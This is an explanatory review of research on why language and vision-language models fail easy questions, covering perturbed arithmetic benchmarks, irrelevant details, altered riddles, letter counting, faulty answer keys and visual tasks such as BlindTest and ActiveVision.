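Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating solutions from their training data. The middle column only weakly supports such a general claim. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and it had little room to improve on 95% because about 5% of GSM8K's questions are faulty. The irrelevant sentences lowered every model's score considerably, which is stronger evidence of a weakness.

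Some of the smaller drops in the middle column may be due to chance, because each original score comes from only 100 questions. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, a test of that size has a standard error of three percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact in their significance test. They concede that their results are not significant under the assumptions preferred by their critics, Ivanova and colleagues, but argue that extensive statistical testing would add little to the paper's main point.

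Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models. Fifty versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, so they used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *u*ₜ + *βv*

Here *p* is the probability of a right answer, *α* sets the overall level, and *u*ₜ adjusts that level for template *t*. The variable *v* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original question, so a negative *β* means the new versions are harder. The effect was significant for 8 of the 20 models. Testing 20 models at the usual 5% threshold would give about one such result by chance, so the new versions probably were harder for some of the models.

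The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. It may still exist in those four, since 100 templates may be too few to detect a small effect. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the researchers did not rerun the test with irrelevant sentences.

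### Irrelevant details

Hardly anyone would subtract the small kiwis, but some of the other questions are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The donation doesn't affect the expected answer, but a person might reasonably assume that it matters, because otherwise there would be no reason to mention it. Unclear questions like this could account for part of the drop.

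Later tests found the same weakness in newer models. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added irrelevant details to 60 Bengali problems for grades 6 to 8. Two such details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. *DAGGER* (2026) reports a larger drop for a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, from 53.7% to 13.0%. The additions that lowered accuracy most gave quantities for people or things related to the one in the question.

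Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on much harder problems: 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each given with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words. The models solved 58.7% of the problems without the passage, and adding it lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models and was practically unchanged for the other. The models also tended to rate a problem as easier when the passage was present.

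These problems are not easy for people, and the passage might mislead students too, so the errors are not competency failures. The experiment still gives evidence about causes, because Akimitsu compared versions of the same problem and used problems that appear in no public source. The models therefore could not have recalled the answer to the exact original, though they may have matched it to a familiar type of problem.

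### Altered riddles

Irrelevant details make a problem harder to read. Other researchers did the opposite and made well-known puzzles easier, which also caused errors.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) starts with 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday is the day after Sunday. As in a contrast set, this small edit changes the right answer.

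Nine models attempted each riddle ten times, and 100 people attempted six riddles each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from answering as if the trick were still there. None of the models used a thinking mode, so the results may understate what they could do. People scored 80.5% on the altered riddles, which shows that not all of them were trivial. For example, "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?" is a peculiar question with several possible answers, and the researchers gave credit for any that made logical sense.

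Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the riddles by giving them the first 40% of each original and asking them to continue it word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Better recall of a riddle was associated with higher odds of solving the original (odds ratio 1.43) and lower odds of solving the altered version (0.76). This would be expected if the models were answering the familiar riddle instead of the altered one they were given.

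Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested this explanation more directly. One of their 97 puzzles has an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some ingenuity. The researchers changed 13 to 15, which makes it easy to see that they can, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. Models that did well on the original puzzles often failed the easy versions, in many cases by reusing steps from the harder solution.

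The researchers then gave 64 of the easy puzzles a new setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever supporters of two different teams meet. Every model did better on these versions, although the logic was the same. The familiar wording had therefore caused the models to fail some easy puzzles that they could otherwise solve.

Generating more reasoning doesn't always prevent this. In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows every month. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. A conventional model gave the answer that the population would stay the same, but a reasoning model interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and computed the usual growth.

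### Walking to return a rental car

A question can suggest a wrong answer without resembling a famous puzzle. For example, someone who has to return a rental car to an agency across the street asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to get there too, as in the car wash question. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions in 20 categories. Each question was meant to be easy for people but to have a tempting wrong answer.

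The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, was right 80.3% of the time, while the two oldest, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, were right 39.7% of the time. On the five questions in which an object has to get to the destination, the models averaged 40%, and GPT-4o was never right. All eight models always got three of the 100 questions wrong and ten others right. Accuracy was on average only 2.6 points lower in Chinese, so English phrasing is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors.

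Tang also measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly on every attempt, a stricter metric called pass^k. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking scored 74.0%. The paper describes ten attempts per question, but its total of 300 responses per model works out to three per question. The results also fit three attempts. One category's score fell by 26.7 points when a model used thinking, which matches 4 out of 15 responses (five questions with three attempts each) but no whole number out of 50. With ten attempts, pass^k scores would probably be lower.

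There was no formal human baseline, so the claim that the questions are trivial is Tang's judgement. Some might fail a check with human solvers, as some of Kelly and colleagues' questions did.

### Letter counting and tokens

Many language models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that they receive text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are common sequences of characters, such as words or parts of words, and the model receives a number for each one. If the tokens are "straw" and "berry", the input doesn't directly show that the second contains two *r*'s.

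*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports frequent errors by GPT-4o in a test of 7,790 words and attributes them to tokens. But splitting a word into tokens doesn't make counting impossible. As *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out, the count for a whole word is the sum of the counts for its parts:

count("strawberry") = count("straw") + count("berry") = 1 + 2 = 3

The number of different tokens is finite, so a model could in principle store the letter counts for each one and add them up.

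*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) examined how properties of a word correlated with accuracy in seven models from 2023 and 2024. A negative correlation means that accuracy tends to fall as the property increases.

| Property of the word | Average correlation with a correct letter count |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens | −0.05 |
| Average letters per token | −0.14 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 |
| Number of times the letter occurs | −0.31 |

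The way a word was split into tokens therefore mattered less than its length and the number of letters to count. Tokens mattered more when the models had to locate a letter. For GPT-4o, the best of the seven, errors in position were most closely related to the length of the token containing the letter. The models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time on average, but located its first occurrence only 44% of the time and its last 32%.

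Tokenization can't explain the errors on the Alice problem, because the same models processed its opening sentence correctly when a different question followed it.

### Common answers and arithmetic slips

A model might also favour answers that are common in its training text. McCoy and colleagues, cited by Malek and colleagues, found that accuracy depends heavily on how likely a task, its input or its answer is to appear in that text. Letter counting provides some support. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small models from the Gemma and Qwen families nearly always gave the same count, typically 1, whatever the word. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) reports that models counted rare letters 6% to 12% better than common ones, so the frequency of what is in the question can also affect accuracy.

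The Alice problem is evidence against a simple version of this explanation. Models reliably answered the question about the total number of girls, which had the same four right answers (7, 3, 5 and 2), so a bias against the number 5 can't explain why GPT-4 failed version 3. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect from the frequency of that kind of question.

Arithmetic slips can't explain the Alice results either, since the only calculation is adding 1 to a number no larger than 6. In the kiwi example, both models did the arithmetic correctly but included a subtraction they shouldn't have. Some of the small models that Długosz and colleagues tested did struggle with arithmetic. With the original prompt, larger numbers were associated with more errors in four of the eight models that had trouble with the new versions.

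The best-supported explanation for the failures on altered puzzles is that models answer the familiar version, since their results improved when the setting was changed. No single cause explains all the failures, and irrelevant details lowered accuracy even on unpublished problems.

### Reasoning, retraining and tools

Reasoning models do better on many of these questions. Later models might have seen the original Alice problem, so Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on a variant about male and female friends and on two harder problems. Averaged over the three, the largest conventional models scored below 20%, while o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%, and their scores varied little between versions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% on the friends problem, but its scores still varied widely between versions. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 94% on MATH-500, a set of competition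 problems, but 0.3% on the friends problem.

The benefit varies a lot between tasks:

| Task | Without reasoning training or a thinking mode | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a paragraph, right at least once in five attempts (Malek and colleagues) | GPT-4o: 15% | o1: 100% |
| School arithmetic with an irrelevant sentence (Mirzadeh and colleagues) | GPT-4o: 63.1% | o1-preview: 77.4% |
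| BrainBench (Tang) | Claude Opus 4.6: 77.3% | Same model: 80.3% |

The first two rows compare different models, so reasoning training may not explain all of the gain. On the economics problems, Akimitsu found no detectable difference in accuracy loss between models with and without reasoning. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points with or without the irrelevant passage, so the passage did just as much harm. The reasoning models in *DAGGER* still lost 14 to 20 points to irrelevant details and used about five times as many tokens as standard models.

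Training on variants tends to fix only those variants. Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the Alice problem, and its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on most versions. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it still did badly on a similar problem that mentions both of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the original problem, showed the same pattern even though the researchers had not trained it. They suspect that its training data included the problem.

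Mirzadeh and colleagues had a similar result. After they trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 arithmetic questions with one extra condition each, it did slightly better on new questions of that kind but worse on questions with two extra conditions. The stronger models they tried also did not regain their accuracy on a question with an irrelevant sentence when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without that sentence. Rewarding a model for using the relevant information may work better. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that this made models significantly more robust to distracting text, although reasoning models remained fragile without it.

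Tools eliminate errors in calculation, but not errors in deciding what to calculate. A one-line program counts the letters in any word, however the word is split into tokens. When Długosz and colleagues had models write code and ran it for them, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect on accuracy. But if a model writes a program that subtracts the five small kiwis, the computer will still return the wrong answer.

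### Which questions models now solve

Newer models get several of the original questions right. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the most advanced ones count the *r*'s in "strawberry" correctly when asked directly. In November 2025, slight variations could still fool ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Misspelling the word with an extra *r* and adding a confusing remark in brackets was enough to fool Gemini. These examples came from a few deliberate attempts, so they don't show how often the models fail. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself, which would make a right answer poor evidence that a model can count letters.

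Changes in presentation are now a minor problem for the strongest models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes 13 ways of reworking competition mathematics problems. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while some open models fell to zero on certain changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception among the nine models that attempted the riddles, as it usually recognised when no trick was needed and answered 91% of all the riddles, original and altered, correctly.

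Progress on trick questions has also been fast. SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, and each model attempts every question five times, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. The early reasoning model o1-preview scored 41.7%. By November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4%, and SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* lists Claude Fable at 81.9%, just below a human average of 83.7%. Tabbit, a benchmark results site, lists a later version, Claude Fable 5.1, at about 86%. The human average comes from only nine people, who each answered some of the questions, so it is too imprecise to show whether people or the best models are ahead. These people also missed about one question in six, so a model's remaining errors can't all count as competency failures.

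## Errors on easy questions as language models grew

Researchers chose many of the riddles and word problems above because they mislead models, so the results don't show how often models fail on ordinary easy tasks. Measuring that requires questions across the full range of difficulty and a measure of how hard people find each one. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 language models from 2020 to 2023 in this way. Those models are long out of date, so the results are best treated as a record of that period.

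### Five tasks from easy to hard

Ten of the models came from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open project by the research group BigScience. Some had only been trained to continue a text, while others had also been trained to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of their answers. For nine of the models, the researchers had versions with and without this further training, so they could separate its effect from that of size.

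| Task | Questions | Measure of difficulty | Example, with the share of people expected to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120: 35% |
| Unscrambling a word | 1,570 | Number of letters | "efe": 18% |
| Naming the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | How little known the city is | Within 27 km of Toronto: 92% |
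| Multiple-choice science, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | People's own estimates | What shining a light through a diamond can do: 37% |
| Reworking information | 730 | Length of the text and amount of change needed | Extracting the domain from an email address: 39% |

The percentages come from a survey in which people estimated how likely others were to fail, and some of the estimates look too pessimistic. Respondents expected about a third of people to get 24,427 + 7,120 wrong, though the sum requires only one carry. "Easy" in this study therefore means easier than the other questions, and some errors on the easiest questions are not competency failures.

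The researchers asked the models each question in 15 wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. A program marked each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, excuses and other output that didn't answer the question.

### Concordance, avoidance and stability

Difficulty concordance is the extent to which a model makes more errors on questions that people find harder. Suppose two models each answer half of the questions correctly. The first gets the easier half right and the harder half wrong, so its concordance is perfect. The second is right half the time at every level of difficulty, so it has no concordance. A user can avoid the first model's errors by asking it only easy questions, but can't avoid the second model's errors by choosing questions according to difficulty.

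The study's measure compares a model's results with that ideal step from success to failure. If the chance of success at difficulty *d* follows the curve

*p*(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *m*))),

where *m* is the level at which the model succeeds half the time, the measure equals the curve's steepest slope, *k*/4. A larger *k* means a sharper boundary between what the model can and can't do. This differs from a correlation. A model whose success rate falls steadily from 60% on the easiest questions to 10% on the hardest has a perfect correlation with difficulty, but it still fails 40% of the easiest ones.

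For avoidance, the researchers looked at the answers that were not correct and computed the share that were wrong rather than avoidant:

incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect)

If a model gives 40 correct, 40 avoidant and 20 incorrect responses, incorrect answers make up one third of the responses that are not correct. If its successor gives 60 correct, 5 avoidant and 35 incorrect responses, that share rises to seven eighths. The successor answers more questions correctly, but 37% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 33% for the earlier model.

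Stability across wordings is the average of two probabilities: that a correct answer stays correct when the wording changes, and that an answer that isn't correct stays that way. It equals 1 if the wording never matters and 0.5 if success with one wording doesn't help predict success with another.

### More right answers, but no safe range

Larger models and those with further training gave more correct answers, and nearly all the models did worse as difficulty rose. But no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the easiest level, after correcting for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no model could be trusted to avoid errors in any range of difficulty. GPT-4 came closest on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

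Models with further training avoided fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none, but wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. Models also did not reliably avoid harder questions more often, so the fact that a model answered was a poor sign that the question was within its ability. The drop in avoidance is somewhat less alarming than it sounds, because early models mostly avoided questions by producing rambling text that contained no answer, rather than by declining out of caution. Still, people can recognise rambling as a failure more easily than a plausible wrong answer.

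Further training made models less sensitive to wording, though some variation remained at every level of difficulty. Some wordings that helped on hard questions led to more errors on easy ones.

The researchers suggest that the results reflect what developers had aimed for. Benchmarks reward a higher total score, which a model can reach without getting all the easy questions right, and training from human ratings had tended to penalise hedged answers. They propose rewarding concordance directly during training and teaching models when to decline to answer.

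### How well people caught the mistakes

In a second survey, people marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said that they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is accepting a wrong answer as correct, which participants typically did with 10% to 40% of wrong answers, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*. This rate was low enough to be safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check.

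Suppose a user gives a model 1,000 easy questions and it gets 50 (5%) wrong. If the user checks every answer but accepts 10% to 40% of the wrong ones, 5 to 20 mistakes get through. People who consider a task easy may not check at all, and then all 50 mistakes get through. Difficulty is the most natural guide to when checking is worthwhile, but it works only if the model rarely fails on questions that look easy.

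### Old models and unusual tasks

Several outside experts raised objections in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Pablo Haya Coll noted that the study omitted GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, because the journal had taken more than a year to publish it. Haya Coll tried some of the study's prompts on o1-preview, which did much better where GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner questioned the choice of tasks because anagrams and long additions are particularly difficult for language models and few people use chatbots for them. Josep Curto pointed out that the human participants were not experts.

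The objection about models is more serious. The tasks also included reformatting dates, schedules and addresses, which is ordinary office work. Both GPT and LLaMA models failed on easy examples of it.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues responded with examples from newer models. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but it turned "myyum" into "mummy", which needs a third *m*, instead of "yummy". o1-mini and o1-preview sometimes spent more than 100 seconds on a very hard question and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. These examples show that such failures still occurred in late 2024, but not how often, because the researchers chose them to make the point.

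Some evidence also suggests that size helps on easy questions. *The Smarter AI Gets, the Less You Can Trust It*, a newsletter's summary of research on bias and variance, reports that larger models became more consistent on easy tasks and less consistent on the hardest. The account is second-hand, and a model can be consistent by making the same mistake every time.

### Errors that belong to the answer key

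Some of the easy questions in the 2024 study may also have been faulty. For example, a sensible person could choose either of two options in the science question about the diamond, making "a lot of bright lights shine" or summoning "a brilliant wave of colour". The addition questions don't have this problem, because a program can compute the right answer.

Vendrow and colleagues cleaned their fifteen older benchmarks to find out how many errors would remain. They call the results platinum benchmarks, meaning question sets on which a perfect score should be possible. They checked random samples from the larger benchmarks. In GSM8K, they removed or relabelled 27 of 300 questions, or 9%, which is higher than the 5% they mention in their introduction.

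| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed or relabelled | Average errors per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 → 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 10.1 → 5.2 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from texts) | 250 | 72 | 26.4 → 2.3 |
| SQuAD2.0 (questions about a passage) | 250 | 90 | 56.2 → 9.9 |
| Navigate (following directions) | 200 | 0 | 5.9 → 5.9 |
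| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 → 15.0 |

The proportion of false errors varied widely between tests. Most errors on the reading tests were false, often because the answer key listed only some of the acceptable answers. SQuAD2.0 also includes deliberately unanswerable questions, some of which are nonsense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" On Winograd, however, nine errors in ten were real. Navigate had no faulty questions because a program generated them.

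On GSM8K, removing or correcting 27 faulty questions eliminated only about five errors per model. The models must often have given the expected answers to these questions anyway, perhaps because they guessed what the writer meant or had seen the questions in training.

Cleaning depends on the reviewers' judgement, which can be partly checked by comparing two teams' work. Vendrow and colleagues reviewed 100 high-school mathematics questions that another team had also reviewed, and the two teams agreed on 99. In the remaining case, the other team's expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

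The models' error rates on the cleaned text questions ranged from 0.75% for o1 at its highest reasoning setting to 11.09% for Mistral Small. Only the three simplest arithmetic sets were almost free of errors. Even a perfect score on those sets is limited evidence of reliability, because one of them has only 100 questions, and a model with a true error rate of 1% would answer all 100 correctly 37% of the time.

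Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Vendrow and colleagues found that more capable models did better on easy questions. Llama 3.1 had an error rate of 4.02% with 70 billion parameters and 1.91% with 405 billion. The two studies covered different models and tasks, so they don't directly conflict. Faulty questions in easy benchmarks could also hide progress, because a more capable model can't do better on a question with no right answer.

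Two of the remaining errors were part of a pattern. When a question asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small usually named the first. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so even though its answer included the fact that this event had happened earlier. The researchers generated more questions of this form, and each of the three models failed more than 85% of them, while other models answered them reliably.

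The other pattern appeared in the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one problem, a school has to transport 67 classrooms of 66 students in buses that seat six. The model correctly computed 67 × 66 / 6 = 737, but then wrote that a fraction of a bus is impossible and rounded up to 738. It made this error more often when the correct answer had few divisors, and 20% of the time when the correct answer was prime.

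### When the key understates ability

Faulty answer keys matter even more on hard questions, because these are harder to write and mark. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six benchmarks whose problems range from undergraduate exercises to research-level questions. Errors on such problems are not competency failures, but the review suggests that much of a low score can come from faults in the test.

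On the three benchmarks that draw on public sources, the reviewers examined 152 cases that the original evaluation had marked as model errors. They attributed 148 of them to faults in the question, the answer key or the marking program. One program marked a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) wrong because the key listed the same number as √6*P*/18.

The other three benchmarks contain original questions written by experts. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026. The last column is each score multiplied by the number of questions.

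| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Right answers, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 96 → 91 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 31 → 43 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 23 → 47 |

On CMT-Benchmark, the score rose because the physicists corrected 29 questions or their answer keys, and the model then got more of them right. On HLE-Physics, the number of right answers hardly changed, and the score rose because the set became smaller. The higher HLE-Physics score is fairer if the discarded questions were faulty. But the reviewers of that benchmark looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any faults that caused its wrong answers to be marked right.

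The official key for CritPt was unavailable, so the physicists worked out their own answers and used a different marking procedure. Under this marking, the model already scored 82.6% on 56 of the questions before anyone repaired them. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in marking rather than from the repairs.

### Predicting success question by question

Users who can't rely on difficulty alone might still be able to predict which questions a model will fail. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, tried to predict failures from the demands of each question. They defined 18 scales, most running from 0 to 5 or more. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is. GPT-4o rated 16,108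 questions on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people who rated a sample of the questions.

The researchers then trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether each of 15 language models would answer a question correctly. They measured how well it separated successes from failures using AUROC, which is the probability that the program gave a better chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, as does using the model's average score as the forecast for every question.

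The program scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Its probabilities were also accurate, differing from outcomes by one to four percentage points on average. A language model trained to make the same predictions did about as well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports "~88% accuracy", which probably refers to the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, a different measure from the percentage of correct predictions.

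This is useful for deciding which model to use or when to have a person do the work. It is less promising for predicting competency failures, since the forecast chance of success will usually be high for an undemanding question. One of the 15 models had abilities of 4.2 to 4.5 on three reasoning scales, while a typical GSM8K question requires only 0 to 2 on them. The model still answered 9.5% of GSM8K questions incorrectly, though faulty questions may account for part of that.

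Other possible warning signs have been poor predictors of failure. Among the trick questions Wu and colleagues tested, how natural a question sounded was almost uncorrelated with how often models failed it (−0.06). Claude Opus 4.7 also tended to fail different questions from the weaker models, so one model's mistakes are an unreliable guide to another's. Tang found that a single category of trick question could include both questions every model solved and questions every model failed.

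Asking the model how hard a question is doesn't solve the problem either. Akimitsu had models rate the difficulty of the economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The models could identify the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest were barely related to whether they could solve them. The irrelevant passages hurt performance most on problems that the models had rated as easy.

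### Whether reasoning models closed the gap

Vendrow and colleagues counted the errors that reasoning models and conventional ones made on the cleaned benchmarks, an early comparison of the two. The table shows their counts, with totals over all 2,752 text questions.

| Model | Type | GSM8K (274) | Winograd (195) | SQuAD2.0 (164) | All text questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high setting | Reasoning | 2 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
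| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1 | 7 | 6 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Conventional | 3 | 3 | 3 | 39 |
| o3-mini, high setting | Reasoning | 1 | 14 | 35 | 62 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Conventional | 7 | 12 | 7 | 66 |

By early 2025, training models to reason had removed many easy errors, but the benefit depended on the task. Reasoning models were better at arithmetic, but a conventional model made the fewest errors on Winograd. o3-mini made almost as many errors in total as GPT-4o, more than half of them on SQuAD2.0. More reasoning helped o1, which made 23 errors at its medium setting and 13 at its high one.

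Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that reasoning models were clearly better at identifying relevant information, the ability that models lacked when they subtracted the small kiwis. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports that a thinking mode raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% on the hardest questions about sentences with many nested clauses. People find such sentences difficult too, so the result is weak evidence about easy questions.

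*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) is one of two studies from late 2026 that compared models and people on the same questions. It covers 160 problems about finding the best explanation. People were right 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved, but only 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models failed. Most of the models' shared errors were therefore on questions that people also found hard.

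*The Shared Word* (2026) describes a test of language models on Dutch word puzzles, each of which three people had attempted. GPT-4o, a conventional model, solved 31.8% of the puzzles that all three people missed and 78.1% of those that all three solved. It did better on the puzzles that were easier for people, but still failed more than a fifth of those that all three solved. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum reasoning setting, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people missed.

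## Visual tasks that require looking more than once

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text. It must first convert each image into a form it can process alongside words, an extra step compared with the text-only riddles and word problems in the last two sections. The conversion can lose details that a person would check by looking again, or the model may fail to use them.

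### How a model takes in a picture

The conversion typically has three steps:

1. A program scales the picture to a size that the model accepts and divides it into small squares called patches.
2. An image encoder, which is a neural network trained on pictures, turns the patches into a fixed sequence of visual tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that describes part of the picture.
3. The language model receives the visual tokens together with the tokens of the question and generates an answer.

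Suppose the program shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 and uses patches 20 pixels wide. A thread three pixels wide in the original is now less than one pixel wide and may disappear. Each patch spans 80 pixels of the original's width, so if two threads cross inside it, the information about which thread goes where has to fit in very few tokens.

Human eyes have a similar limit, because they see fine detail only near the centre of gaze, but a person unsure about a crossing can look at it again. The usual vision-language model encodes the picture once, before it starts reasoning. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Exam for Active Observers* that the model can still take a kind of second look by shifting its attention between visual tokens as it reasons. But it can't recover a detail that the tokens never contained, unless a tool gives it an enlarged view.

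### Crossing lines and extra legs

A wrong answer about a picture could therefore mean that the tokens lack the necessary detail or that the language model doesn't use it. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence for the second explanation. Its test, BlindTest, has seven very simple tasks, such as saying whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross, or which letter of a word is circled. Four leading models averaged 58.07% accuracy. They had trouble mainly when shapes overlapped or were close together, and changing the resolution or line thickness didn't solve the problem.

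The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the encoders' output and found that it contained enough information to solve the tasks. Similarly, the Waterbirds classifiers could recognise the birds but didn't always use that information.

Other tests from the same period include BLINK, a collection of visual tasks that people can do almost instantly, and the altered pictures in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). For some of these pictures, researchers added one leg to each of 91 well-known animals (23 birds and 68 mammals) and saved each picture at three sizes, which gave 273 images. A model that answers from its general knowledge of dogs will say that a five-legged dog has four legs, while a person who counts them will say five. Removing the backgrounds nearly doubled accuracy, so the surroundings, like the grass around a cow, seem to have encouraged the usual answer.

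ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* lists scores on these tests for four models from early 2026. It also covers BabyVision, a set of basic visual tasks on which adults average about 94%.

| Test | Seed2.0 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlindTest | 98.6% | 97.5% | 84.2% | 77.2% |
| BLINK | 79.5% | 77.1% | 70.3% | 68.1% |
| Altered pictures | 77.4% | 50.6% | 28.0% | 21.4% |
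| BabyVision | 60.6% | 49.7% | 37.4% | 16.2% |

The best models had nearly solved BlindTest within two years, but they had made less progress on the altered pictures, where GPT-5.2 was wrong almost three times out of four. The two tests require different things because a picture of a dog strongly suggests four legs, while nothing in BlindTest suggests an answer in advance.

Most models also still had difficulty following a line. On BabyVision's line-tracing task, Gemini scored 83.3% and most of the others scored zero, according to The Decoder. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* reports that models could not trace lines without colour cues or some other aid.

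### The 17 tasks of ActiveVision

People trace a line by moving their eyes along it. *ActiView* (2024) introduced questions that require a model to zoom in on part of a picture or shift its view to find missing information. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published ActiveVision, a harder test of whether models can keep returning to a picture as they reason.

The tasks were designed so that no short description of the picture is enough to answer the question. A red circle above a blue square is easy to describe, but 20 randomly scattered dots form 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs, each with its own distance and direction. The shapes have irregular outlines without names, and the routes are random curves with many bends.

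For each question, a program makes a plain drawing and records the right answer. An image generator, GPT-image-2, then turns the drawing into a realistic photograph while keeping the positions, labels and connections the same. For example, tangled loops become ropes on driftwood, and a chain of arrows becomes stones linked by footprints. The models receive only the realistic version.

The 17 tasks have five questions each, for a total of 85. Three people and six models answered every question. The models ran at their highest thinking effort, which let them generate as much intermediate reasoning as their settings allowed. The table shows the six models' results added together.

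| Group | Tasks | Example | Right answers, six models | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed scanning | 5 | Count the separate loops in a tangle of ropes | 13 of 150 (9%) | 95% |
| Sequential traversal | 5 | Follow a curve and list the labels it passes | 5 of 150 (3%) | 100% |
| Visual attribute transfer | 7 | Count the shapes that match a template | 12 of 210 (6%) | 94% |

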